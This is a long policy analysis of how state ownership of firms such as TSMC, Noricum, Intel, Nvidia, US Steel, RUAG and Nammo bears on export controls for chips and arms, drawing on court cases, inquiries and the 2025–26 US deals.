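The cases of TSMC and UMC give only weak support to the view that state ownership strengthens control. TSMC, the state-linked company, asked permission, while UMC, the private one, appeared to go round the rules. But the courts did not find that UMC's Tsao and Hsuan had committed a crime. The rules dealt with investment, and it was unclear whether they covered advice given in the hope of shares later. TSMC's compliance is also weak evidence for the value of a state director. The government knew about the Shanghai plant because TSMC filed an application, as any company wanting to build openly would have had to do.

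Taiwan has tightened its controls, which apply regardless of who owns the company. Since 2023 the government has listed the know-how for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer among the core technologies whose unauthorised transfer is a serious crime. In June 2025 it added Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need an export licence to send them controlled goods. In late 2025 officials said the processes TSMC uses abroad should be at least two generations behind its best at home.

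The state's seat on TSMC's board did not keep the company's chips from reaching Huawei, which American rules had barred TSMC from supplying since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor. The chip appears to have reached Huawei through another Chinese customer, Sophgo, which denied any link. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS sent TSMC an "is informed" letter that halted its shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Unlike at Kongsberg, where some employees knew the truth and kept it from the state, TSMC said that it had not known where the chips were going. If so, its directors had nothing to pass on to the state.

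### Noricum's guns for Iraq and Iran

In Austria, a minister did ask the owner to check. The company was Noricum, a subsidiary of the state-owned steelmaker VOEST-Alpine, which had moved into weapons in the late 1970s to save jobs during the steel crisis. Noricum's main product was a howitzer with a range of about 39 kilometres, and 1,600 people worked on it in the town of Liezen.

Austria is neutral, and its law forbade arms exports to countries at war. The interior minister decided on each licence with the agreement of the foreign and defence ministers, after consulting the chancellor. According to Riegler's *Macht's es unter der Tuchent* (2016), the government approved 873 applications between 1978 and 1982. The chancellor's office objected to 28, the foreign ministry to 25 and the interior ministry to four.

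Ministers could block exports when they wanted to. In 1980 the tank maker Steyr-Daimler-Puch, which belonged mostly to a state-owned bank, wanted to sell more than 100 tanks to Chile's military government. The head of the trade unions supported the sale and the cabinet was split. Interior Minister Erwin Lanc blocked it by refusing to sign, because Chile might use the tanks against its own people. A year later the government approved tank exports to Argentina's military government.

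Noricum's problem was that the countries that most wanted howitzers were at war. According to the parliamentary inquiry, Noricum sent 213 to Jordan between 1981 and 1985, and 140 more to Iran from 1985. The guns sent to Jordan ended up in Iraq, which was at war with Iran. For the Iranian sales Noricum used false Libyan papers at first, and later false papers naming countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Thailand.

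Warnings began to reach Austrian officials early.

| Date | What officials heard | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | In Baghdad, Saddam Hussein asked Lanc about overdue artillery | Lanc replied that the guns were for Jordan |
| January 1983 | An Iranian diplomat told Vienna that guns for Jordan would go on to Iraq. If Austria could not prevent that, he said, Iran would be satisfied with the chance to buy Austrian arms too, though it was not seeking this for the time being | Exports to Jordan continued |
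| July 1985 | Austria's ambassador-designate in Athens, Herbert Amry, reported that guns sold to Libya were going to Iran | Managers showed their papers to a minister |
| August 1985 | Journalists opened a container marked for Libya and found instructions in Persian | Noricum's guns were unloaded in Tripoli in front of an Austrian trade official, then put back on the ship |
| 1986 | The ambassador in Washington saw satellite pictures of the guns in Iran | Deliveries continued until 1987 |

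Amry's report led to the check. Interior Minister Karl Blecha later said the report did not give firm grounds for suspicion, so the plan was to confront the managers and have a representative of the owner look at their files. On 11 July 1985 Noricum's managers showed the Libyan contract and other documents to Ferdinand Lacina, the minister responsible for state industry. An official note recorded that the papers pointed only to Libya and gave no sign of misconduct. The next day the foreign ministry accepted the Libyan certificate, and Noricum resumed the deliveries it had paused. Amry had died of a heart attack on the night of 11–12 July. His death started rumours of murder, but the police found no evidence for them.

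Amry had cabled Vienna that Iran was paying for the guns. A licensing office sees contracts and certificates, which a dishonest exporter can forge, but a sole owner can send an auditor to find out who has been paying the company. The state had that power over Noricum, but its representative looked at the documents the managers brought instead.

How much ministers knew is still disputed. Peter Unterweger, who ran Noricum, said that everyone involved had agreed to use a third country, though he had an interest in spreading the blame. He also said that during a state visit to India in 1984, the Indians wanted to know whether Austria would keep delivering if a war broke out. The head of VOEST-Alpine told Chancellor Fred Sinowatz to say yes, according to Unterweger, and Sinowatz did. Blecha still insisted in 2008 that neither he, Sinowatz nor Foreign Minister Leopold Gratz could have known that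 the guns were going to Iran.

The parliamentary inquiry of 1989–90 found that the authorities had received an almost unmanageable amount of information about the diversions. It blamed ministers for giving parliament false answers and for not going to the prosecutors. It also thought that concern for jobs might have made officials less willing, consciously or not, to check exports closely.

The courts treated the politicians more leniently than the managers. In 1991 they convicted 14 managers, though on appeal seven went free and the others got lighter sentences. In 1993 a court acquitted Sinowatz, Blecha and Gratz of abusing their office and endangering Austria's neutrality, but gave Blecha a suspended sentence for falsifying evidence and suppressing documents. The ministers had the warnings, but no court found that they knowingly allowed the guns to be exported.

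Private ownership would not necessarily have kept Austria out of the trade. Sweden was also neutral and had stricter rules, but its arms maker Bofors, then privately owned, shipped explosives and gunpowder to Iran through East Germany between 1981 and 1985. Prosecutors investigated its managers twice, and both cases ended in acquittals.

### What ownership revealed

In these cases, the licensing authority learned of forbidden sales from a trader with a grudge, an ambassador, two journalists and a firm that takes chips apart. None of them had any obligation to the owner, and in no case did the information come through a shareholding.

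Ownership did give Norway and Austria unusual access to company records. Norway could have asked Kongsberg for its Soviet contracts at any time in the 1970s, and Austria could have gone through Noricum's bank records, whereas Japan would have needed legal grounds to do the same at Toshiba Machine. But an owner has to suspect something for this access to be useful, and both governments were inclined to trust companies they had built up for jobs and technology. Austria's half-hearted check may even have done harm, because it gave ministers written assurance that all was well.

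State owners may prevent more doubtful sales than these known cases suggest, because a sale that a state director quietly stopped would cause no scandal and probably leave no record. Kongsberg and Noricum are still strong evidence against relying on owners to stop such sales. Both companies were wholly state-owned, and both kept up the deception for years. A government with a few percent of a company and no vote of its own would have had less chance of noticing.

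## The United States, Intel and the cut of chip sales to China

Critics of the recent American deals worry more that officials will go easy on a company whose success earns the government money than about what the government can learn as an owner. Washington has sought money from such companies or power over them by taking shares in Intel, asking Nvidia and AMD for a percentage of their sales to China, and taking a veto over some decisions at US Steel.

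### Intel's grants become shares

In 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.8 billion in CHIPS Act grants for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. It added up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Intel would receive the factory money as it reached agreed milestones. By late June 2025 it had received $2.2 billion and earned another $850 million that the government had not yet paid, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026). Richard Paisner is an Intel shareholder who is suing to undo the deal Intel then made with the government.

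On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million new shares to the Commerce Department in exchange for $8.9 billion in federal money that had not yet been paid. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, Commerce would pay $5.7 billion of factory grants early and receive 274.6 million shares, at $20.74 each. For $3.2 billion of Secure Enclave money, Intel put 158.7 million shares in escrow until the money arrives, at $20 each. The average price is $20.47, the figure in Intel's press release. Trump valued the whole stake at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 a share, so the government got its shares about a fifth below their market price.

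The escrow terms favour the government. If it never pays some of the Secure Enclave money, for whatever reason, Commerce still gets half of the shares tied to that money, and Intel cancels the other half. Commerce would receive 158.7 million shares if the government paid the full $3.2 billion, and 79.4 million for free if it paid nothing. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the extra 79.4 million shares are worth more than $3.2 billion, or about $40 each. At $25 a share, the government stood to gain more by withholding the money. Intel's shares have since risen well above $40, so the government now has a financial reason to pay.

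Intel also gave Commerce five-year warrants for 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. Commerce can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. The warrants make it expensive for Intel to sell off its factories, so they work partly like a golden share.

The government's Intel shares carry votes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lutnick had told CNBC a few days before the deal that they would not. Commerce must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, but it can vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. It had to keep the shares for a year after the deal closed, and can sell them after that only through widely marketed offerings run by a group of banks.

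Commerce released Intel from most of its obligations under the factory grants, as far as the law allows. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025), objected that Intel no longer had to build the factories it had planned. Warren had earlier backed a proposal to require shares, warrants or senior debt in return for CHIPS Act money, so she was objecting to the terms, not to government shareholding. Her criticism also matters for licensing, because the government gave up its power to insist on the factories and most of its freedom to vote its shares. It now holds mainly a financial asset, whose value rises and falls with Intel's prospects.

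Those prospects depend on foreign customers. China accounted for 29 percent of Intel's revenue in 2024, more than the United States did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt*. Intel warned investors that Washington's large shareholding could expose the company to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions abroad. It also warned that the shareholding, combined with the government's power over laws affecting the company, might deter potential partners in mergers and similar deals. Intel's summary of the agreement does not mention export licences, and none of the voting terms gives Commerce a say over individual foreign sales.

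### How Commerce got the shares

On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Four days later Tan met him at the White House. According to Paisner's complaint, Trump later said that the two had made a "little deal" for a tenth of the company so that Tan could keep his job. If that is what happened, the president gave up a stated concern about Chinese influence in exchange for shares.

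*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's reporting on Intel's internal records from the lawsuit. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider how useful the administration's support could be, for instance in winning customers. The directors did not find the proposed economic terms attractive, according to the board's minutes, but they approved the deal two days later.

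Shapiro did not say what the consequences might be. His department controlled the grants and also decides on Intel's export licences. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the legal liability of company directors, notes that the government can now be Intel's regulator, grant-giver, military customer and shareholder at once. It expects shareholders to argue that directors in this position put their relationship with the regulator ahead of the company's value. Officials' power over Intel may also have helped them get the shares, whereas the usual worry about a dual role is that a financial stake makes officials lenient.

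Paisner filed his suit in a Delaware court in March 2026. He argues that no law lets the government acquire Intel shares, so the contract is void and the court should cancel the shares. He accuses the directors of giving in to extortion and of relying on a conflicted law firm, Skadden, which had agreed to provide $100 million of free legal work in a deal with the administration. He also objects to the voting terms, saying the directors could have issued nonvoting shares but instead gave themselves control over how Commerce votes 9.9 percent of the company.

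Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both sides have a point about whether the government paid for its shares. As of its last report before the deal, Intel had earned only $850 million of the $5.7 billion in factory money. It still had to reach milestones to earn the remaining $4.8 billion or so, and Commerce could have withheld money if it failed. Commerce gave up that right, which benefited Intel, so Trump's boast that he paid "zero" is wrong. But Intel already had a signed contract for the grants, which its finance chief had called "ironclad", and it got no new money.

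The Commerce Department moved the case to a federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The former assistant secretary of defense who doubts that the stakes are legal welcomed the suit in the Financial Times because he thinks the shareholders are doing a job that Congress seems unable to do. The court has set a hearing for 10 December 2026.

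### A percentage of chip sales to China

The government owned no shares in Nvidia or AMD when it asked them for money. Earlier in 2025, BIS had sent both companies "is informed" letters requiring licences for chips they sold to China. Nvidia's main product there was the H20, an AI chip less powerful than its best. The new requirement led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises Nvidia's accounts.

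In July 2025 the administration said it would approve H20 exports as part of a deal with Beijing. It had not yet granted the licences when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in August. Trump told reporters he had wanted Nvidia "to pay us as a country something" in return for releasing it from the restrictions. He asked for 20 percent of the revenue and settled for 15. The administration issued the licences two days later, according to Deccan Herald.

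The payment may explain when the licences were issued, but it can't explain the decision to allow the sales, which the administration had announced a month earlier. The arrangement did not come out of the ordinary review. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports that some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of it from the news.

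The 15 percent cut was barely formalised in law. A BIS official said that the licences did not include it as a condition. Fortune (2025) reported that in late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reported that Nvidia would not pay until it saw "a true regulatory document". The company also warned investors that paying could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

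By its November 2025 accounts, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under the new licences, so the government's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a second arrangement that would let Nvidia sell its more advanced H200 chip, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to China for a 25 percent fee to the government (Pillsbury, a law firm). This time the administration published rules. In January 2026 BIS switched from presuming it would deny export licenses for such chips to reviewing applications case by case, and the next day Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under Section 232, a law that lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds.

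The United States can use an import tariff to take a share of chip sales to China because of a restriction in the BIS rule. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* explains that the relaxed policy covers exports from the United States but not re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another. Companies such as Nvidia have chips made in Taiwan. To use the relaxed policy, Nvidia must bring an H200 into the United States, where customs charges the tariff, and then export it to China under a licence. The government collects $25 million on every $100 million worth of chips imported this way.

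The president's proclamation does not connect the tariff with the China licences, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* points out. But the White House fact sheet names the same two chips that BIS had made easier to license. A legal analysis on LexBlog concludes that the tariff and the rule together appear to carry out the December deal. The National Law Review advises importers to plan for both the duty and the licence.

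Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. They made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). If the import value matched the sale price, the tariff on them came to less than about $220 million. Lincicome's estimate of up to $333 million by September is higher, perhaps because it includes later shipments or sales by AMD.

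The arrangement is still in force, but there are almost no sales for it to apply to. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter and assumes no data-centre computing sales to China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). In the earlier worked example, a percentage of revenue earned the government far more from a single sale than a 9.9 percent stake did. But the government's paper gain on Intel was about $32 billion in late October 2026, roughly a hundred times the highest estimate of what the H200 arrangement has collected so far.

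### Can the government charge for a licence?

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration of any application for a license". When the 15 percent deal became public, several former officials told Export Compliance Daily that it might break the 2018 law. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under Biden, said the authority for the deal was "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

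The administration gave little legal reply. Commerce and BIS did not answer Export Compliance Daily's requests for comment. Trump defended the deal on its merits, saying the H20 was "obsolete" and China already had an equivalent.

A government lawyer could have argued that the payment was not a tax because Nvidia and AMD agreed to it. But Trump described the money as the price of lifting a restriction that his administration had imposed, which makes the agreement sound less voluntary. A more promising argument is that the 2018 law forbids fees for handling an application, whereas the companies would pay only when they sold chips. That reading would leave the law with little force, because officials who could not charge $100 to read an application could still demand millions for approving it.

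Moving the charge to imports avoids the wording of both laws, because a tariff is neither a tax on exports nor a fee for a licence. The substance has changed little, however. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the tariff applies when the imported chips are for customers outside the United States. A court that went by the text would treat the tariff as an ordinary import duty, but one that considered its economic effect might treat it as a tax on goods passing through the country to buyers abroad.

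Courts may never decide the question, because the companies paying have little reason to sue. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, predicted in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would not challenge a deal they had agreed to, but that other exporters would sue if such fees became routine. Shareholders might also sue. Paisner, the plaintiff in the Intel case, sued Nvidia in April 2026 for internal records, according to *特朗普政府被曝施压英特尔交出股权，美国未付费获得10%股份* (2026), a summary of WIRED's story by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

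Harrell's larger objection was that the money gives agencies a perverse reason to issue licences that harm national security. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, raised the same concern. The incentive affects the president, who negotiated the percentages himself, and the senior officials who answer to him. It does not reach BIS directly, because customs collects the tariff. An anonymous former Commerce official told WIRED that the department no longer cared much about creating jobs or making America more competitive, and mainly wanted to know whether a company would pay the government in cash. This is one person's view of dealings with companies in general, but if accurate, it describes an attitude that a licensing office should be protected from.

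### A veto at US Steel

The government earns no money from its golden share in US Steel. Under the terms Lutnick announced, the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close plants before agreed dates. Lincicome cites the government's use of the share to keep the Granite City plant running as one of the ways that government stakes have corrupted American businesses.

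Granite City is the clearest American example of a state holding that changed what a company did, though no export licence was involved. It matters for export control because a veto over moving production abroad can keep know-how at home as effectively as a licence requirement. When BIS refuses a licence, it must give reasons, other departments review the case and the company can appeal. A phone call to a chief executive about a golden share involves none of these steps. The veto therefore gives the president more control and the company less protection. Its use also depends entirely on what the president wants, which in Granite City was to keep a plant open.

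The deals compare as follows.

| | Intel | Nvidia and AMD, August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD, from January 2026 | US Steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company wanted | Grants that the government had already awarded | Licences to sell H20-class chips to China | Licences to sell H200-class chips to China | Approval of its sale to Nippon Steel |
| What the government took | 433.3 million shares, some in escrow, and warrants | 15% of revenue, by informal agreement | 25% import tariff | A golden share |
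| What it gains from one more licensed export | A possible rise in the share price | 15% of the sale | 25% of the import value | Nothing |
| Money so far | Paper gain of about $32 billion | At most $7.5 million from Nvidia by the November 2025 accounts | As much as $333 million by September 2026 | None |
| Main legal doubt | Whether any law lets Commerce take the shares | Export-tax ban and licence-fee rule | Whether the tariff is really an export tax | Whether the president should have such control |

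### Did Intel get easier licences?

Intel's export licences were controversial before the government owned shares in the company. Intel sold laptop processors to Huawei under a licence from the first Trump administration, while AMD sought a similar licence without success. In May 2024 the Biden administration revoked Huawei licences held by Intel and by Qualcomm, which makes phone chips. BIS had therefore treated Intel better than AMD when the state owned no shares in either company, so if Intel does better than AMD on a future licence, the shareholding will be only one possible reason.

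Licensing since August 2025 is difficult to compare because American law keeps individual applications confidential, so the public usually learns of a licence only when a company or an official mentions it. The rules for whole classes of goods are public, and they show no sign of favouring Intel. The January 2026 relaxation was written around chips that Nvidia and AMD sell, and Intel, which by Paisner's account largely missed the AI boom, probably gained little from the change. On this evidence, the companies that agreed to pay a percentage of sales did better than Intel, which handed over shares. But the payments may not be why, because Nvidia had the chips that China wanted and was already pressing for permission to sell them before a percentage was proposed.

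Commerce could use "is informed" letters against Intel's competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). So the department that owns the Intel shares can impose a licence requirement on one rival by itself. The letters to Nvidia and AMD in 2025 can't have been meant to protect that stake, because BIS sent them months before the Intel deal. But any future letter to an Intel competitor will raise the suspicion that Commerce is protecting its investment, whatever the letter's real purpose.

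Any favouritism towards Intel is easier to see in who does business with it. Lincicome writes that Nvidia and SpaceX have announced tie-ups with Intel, reportedly under pressure from the White House. Japan's SoftBank invested $2 billion in Intel days after news of the government's stake leaked. Nvidia's case stands out because it needs export licences from the department that owns part of Intel. Nobody has shown that a licence depended on the tie-up. But a company in Nvidia's position might help Intel without being asked. That would leave no evidence, and licensing would still be a way of raising the value of the government's shares.

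### The blacklist and the trade truce

As of July 2026, BIS had not added any organisations to its Entity List since October 2025. CSIS calls this the longest gap since 2008. Such a pause helps American companies that sell to China, because each new listing can mean losing a customer. Intel gets 29 percent of its revenue from China, so it has more to gain than most.

The timing, however, suggests that diplomacy stopped the additions. BIS was still adding names in the weeks after its parent department became a part-owner of Intel. At the end of October 2025 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce, under which Washington suspended for a year a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The administration had already negotiated over export controls that July, when it promised H20 licences as part of a deal with Beijing,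 a step Export Compliance Daily described as rare. The truce would explain why the additions stopped for every industry at once. Most listings have nothing to do with chips that Intel sells, so the Intel stake would not explain this.

Officials' general dislike of new rules may have contributed. Members of both parties pressed Kessler at the July hearing, where Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why BIS had not acted on a letter from four committee chairmen about high-risk sectors such as chipmaking equipment and subsea cables. Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so it probably had not simply lost interest in export controls. It seems to have preferred enforcing the existing rules to making new ones that would upset Beijing.

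### The November 2026 chip rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule tightening controls on AI chips in overseas data centres. A Chinese company that can't import advanced American chips can rent computing power from a data centre elsewhere that has them. The rule is meant to stop companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, from training advanced AI this way. Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must now investigate their customers and anyone who indirectly owns or controls them. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Lutnick judged the risk of diversion there unusually high.

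A government that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to write this rule, which could reduce American chipmakers' sales in five countries and therefore the tax they pay. But the rule is a poor test of how shareholding affects policy, because the companies with the most to lose are Nvidia and AMD, in which the state had bought no stake. A rule that made Intel lose a large market would be much better evidence that the government can restrict a company it partly owns.

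A scandal at Nvidia may also have hastened the rule. Days earlier, Huang had resigned from the company after reports of relationships with employees and with a Chinese business associate. The associate reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China. According to the Chinese summary of WIRED's story, Trump announced on 23 November that he had persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. The government owned no stake in Nvidia, and it owned none in Intel when Trump demanded in August 2025 that Intel's chief executive resign. Both episodes suggest that the president's influence over these companies comes mainly from powers he already had, including export licensing.

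Companies with chip sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences, so how strictly BIS applies the rule should become clearer from February 2027.

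## Legal limits and the separation of owner from licensing authority

Washington could ask for a percentage of Nvidia's sales to China because American law lets officials decide whether to allow them. Swiss law gave the government far less choice when the state-owned arms company RUAG applied in early 2023 to sell 96 Leopard 1 tanks for use in Ukraine. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, refused that June.

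### Who owns RUAG and who licenses it

The Swiss state owns all of RUAG MRO, which repairs and maintains equipment for the Swiss army. The government wants about 80 percent of the company's revenue to come from the army. The defence ministry and the Federal Finance Administration act jointly as owner, according to *Aufsicht und Steuerung der RUAG MRO durch den Bund* (2026), a report by the upper house's oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungskommission des Ständerates. Both meet the company's managers every quarter. The Federal Council sets the company's goals for four years at a time and makes the final decision on who chairs the board, but since 2022 no director has taken instructions from the government.

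The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), part of the economics ministry, licenses arms exports and passes politically difficult cases to the Federal Council. One ministry therefore manages the state's ownership of RUAG and another licenses its exports, but both answer to the seven-member Federal Council.

### The tanks in Italy

In 2016 RUAG paid an agency of the Italian defence ministry €4.5 million for 100 used Leopard 1 tanks and a large stock of spare parts. RUAG had planned to buy only once it had a committed customer. It left the tanks in an Italian warehouse and over the next few years found a lasting buyer for only four. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the German arms maker Rheinmetall wanted to buy the other 96, repair them and deliver them to Ukraine through a third country. *Prüfung der Einhaltung der Vorgaben bei Geschäften mit dem Leopard 1 Panzer* (2024), by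 the Swiss federal audit office (Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle), reconstructs what followed.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | RUAG asks SECO informally about the sale. SECO answers the same day that it should need no licence |
| 20 January | The defence ministry tells RUAG that, as owner, it sees nothing against the sale, but that RUAG must wait for SECO's formal decision |
| 13 February | RUAG and Rheinmetall sign a contract, which Rheinmetall can leave if the Swiss authorities refuse |
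| 24 February | SECO rejects RUAG's formal preliminary request |
| 27 April | RUAG files a full application |
| 22 June | Minutes of a meeting between RUAG and its owner note that selling the tanks could improve cash flow |
| 28 June | The Federal Council refuses |

SECO probably wasn't favouring a state company when it gave its first answer. It offers informal advice to the whole industry, and it treated this deal as arms trading because the tanks were already in Italy. Swiss dealers with a basic permit need no separate licence to trade with a list of mostly Western countries. Six weeks later, SECO reviewed the formal request and applied the sanctions rules on Ukraine, which ruled out the sale.

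The defence ministry behaved much as advocates of separation would want. It had a financial interest in the sale, said it had no objection, and left the decision to the licensing authority. RUAG's *Request for the sale of Leopard 1 A5 battle tanks* says the ministry was never involved in the decision to sell. That is generous, since the auditors point out that the ministry could have stopped the deal at any time before RUAG signed.

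### Why the law said no

Switzerland's War Materiel Act requires a licence to export arms, and officials may not grant one for a country involved in an armed conflict. The foreign ministry (EDA)'s summary, *Faktenblatt Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial*, adds that under the international law of neutrality, a neutral state that restricts arms exports to one side in a war must apply the same restriction to the other side if the material matters to the conflict. Switzerland had joined the European Union's sanctions on Russia, so it could not bar arms for Russia and allow tanks for Ukraine.

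The Federal Council (2023) said the request was "inconsistent with applicable law" and that it had given priority to neutrality and to applying the law reliably. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had reportedly asked Switzerland to release the same 96 tanks, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects proposal to export weapons to Ukraine*, and Germany, Denmark and Spain had asked it to let Swiss-made arms reach Ukraine.

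Switzerland treated private manufacturers no more favorably. It had already refused to let Germany pass on ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft guns, which a private company had made in Switzerland.

In October 2023 the state's own procurement office applied for a licence to sell 25 decommissioned Leopard 2 tanks back to their manufacturer in Germany. The Federal Council agreed after Germany gave assurances about where the tanks would stay. The government stood to gain from both sales, but it approved only this one because the other was illegal.

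### What the refusal cost

The auditors redacted the price in Rheinmetall's contract, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much RUAG lost. RUAG valued the tanks at zero in its accounts. The Italian seller had valued them at between €9,000 and €96,000 each, and people the auditors interviewed put their scrap value at €5,000 to €10,000.

The refusal mostly delayed RUAG's sale of the tanks. In June 2025 RUAG sold 71 of them to Rheinmetall under a contract that, according to RUAG, rules out resale to Ukraine. It later sold Rheinmetall the remaining 25, after settling a dispute with a German firm that claimed to own them, and called that sale profitable. Because Rheinmetall had also offered in 2023 to take over the warehouse contract, the refusal left RUAG paying €18,000 a month for storage, or about €410,000 by June 2025.

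That is far less than the €409 million that France lost on the Mistral warships, so the case is a weak test of whether money sways an owner. The diplomatic damage was greater. Reuters reported that a Centre party lawmaker told parliament that neighbouring countries had stopped buying Swiss arms because of the export rules. If she was right, the policy hurt the whole Swiss arms industry, including companies with no state shareholder. The law held despite pressure from friendly governments, which was probably harder to resist than RUAG's financial interest.

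### Voters loosen the rules

Parliament had earlier refused to let the cabinet depart from the licensing criteria. According to Swissinfo, opponents of allowing such departures say this refusal helped persuade campaigners to withdraw a popular initiative against arms exports to countries in civil war. Parliament revived the idea in December 2023 and passed a broader revision of the Act in December 2025. Left-wing parties and campaign groups gathered more than 75,000 signatures to force a referendum. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 percent of voters backed the new rules, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026).

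The revision makes three changes that matter here:

- Officials will approve exports to 36 partner states, even ones at war, unless extraordinary circumstances exist and Switzerland's interests require a refusal. The government says a partner must not use the arms in that war.
- Buyers will no longer always need Swiss consent to pass arms on to another country.
- The cabinet may depart from the licensing criteria in extraordinary circumstances, if the country's foreign or security interests require it. The text put to voters, Bundesblatt's *Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (2026), makes it tell parliament's security committees within 24 hours of a single decision, and limits any general exception to four years.

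RUAG's 2023 application would probably still fail, because Ukraine is not a partner state. The Swiss cabinet (Bundesrat) also explains in *Änderung des Kriegsmaterialgesetzes (KMG)* (2024) that it must still respect neutrality law when it uses the new power. But a partner that buys Swiss tanks without promising to keep them could later send them to Ukraine.

The change makes the state's ownership of RUAG more important. Under the old ban, the cabinet's financial interest hardly mattered because the cabinet had no legal way to act on it. Now the cabinet will have to judge what counts as an extraordinary circumstance, and RUAG's order book could influence that judgement. President Guy Parmelin defended the revision by saying that the domestic arms industry cannot survive on the home market alone, an argument that also applies to RUAG.

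### What the Swiss owner missed

Owning RUAG gave the Swiss government a way to apply its export rules abroad. The Federal Council's goals for the company require its foreign sites to follow the principles of Swiss export law. For some assemblies, the sites must get the customer to confirm that it has built them into a larger product, so that it can't pass them on unchanged. RUAG's German subsidiary didn't ask for these confirmations because German law doesn't require them. RUAG's board nonetheless reported that the company had fully met the goal in 2023.

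The owner was also slow to learn of problems at RUAG. The company mentioned the tanks in Italy in a 2021 quarterly report, but the defence ministry says it only became consciously aware of them in January 2023. In 2019 a whistleblower had written to RUAG's chairman and the defence minister about improper deals in tank parts. RUAG let the accused manager draft most of the reply, and the ministry accepted it without investigating, much as Austria had accepted Noricum's papers. Auditors later found clear signs of fraud.

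The Control Committee of the Swiss Council of States (Geschäftsprüfungskommission des Ständerates) thinks part of the problem is that a single ministry can be a company's owner, customer, subsidiser and regulator at once. It wants the government to consider putting all federal shareholdings under one central office.

### Norway's split

Norway has gone further in that direction. Its trade ministry manages most of the state's commercial shareholdings, including half of the ammunition maker Nammo and just over half of Kongsberg Gruppen, the successor to the arms maker in the 1980s scandal. The Finnish defence group Patria owns the other half of Nammo, and Kongsberg owns 49.9 percent of Patria, which brings the Norwegian state's financial interest in Nammo to about 62 percent.

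Norway's foreign ministry is responsible for export licensing, and since January 2025 a separate directorate for export control and sanctions under the ministry has handled the applications. The government's white papers on state ownership say that the state acts as shareholder through the general meeting and leaves the running of companies to their boards. The licensing rules come from an export control act of December 1987, passed months after the Kongsberg affair became public, and from a 1959 resolution in which parliament declared that Norway would not sell arms to areas at war or under threat of war, or to countries in civil war.

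The war in Yemen tested the arrangement. The United Arab Emirates joined the Saudi-led bombing in March 2015, and Norwegian arms and ammunition exports to the Emirates rose from about 41 million kroner that year to 79 million in 2016. In December 2017 the foreign ministry suspended ammunition exports to the Emirates, which affected Nammo, and withdrew existing licences. It said it had no evidence that anyone had used Norwegian ammunition in Yemen and was acting as a precaution.

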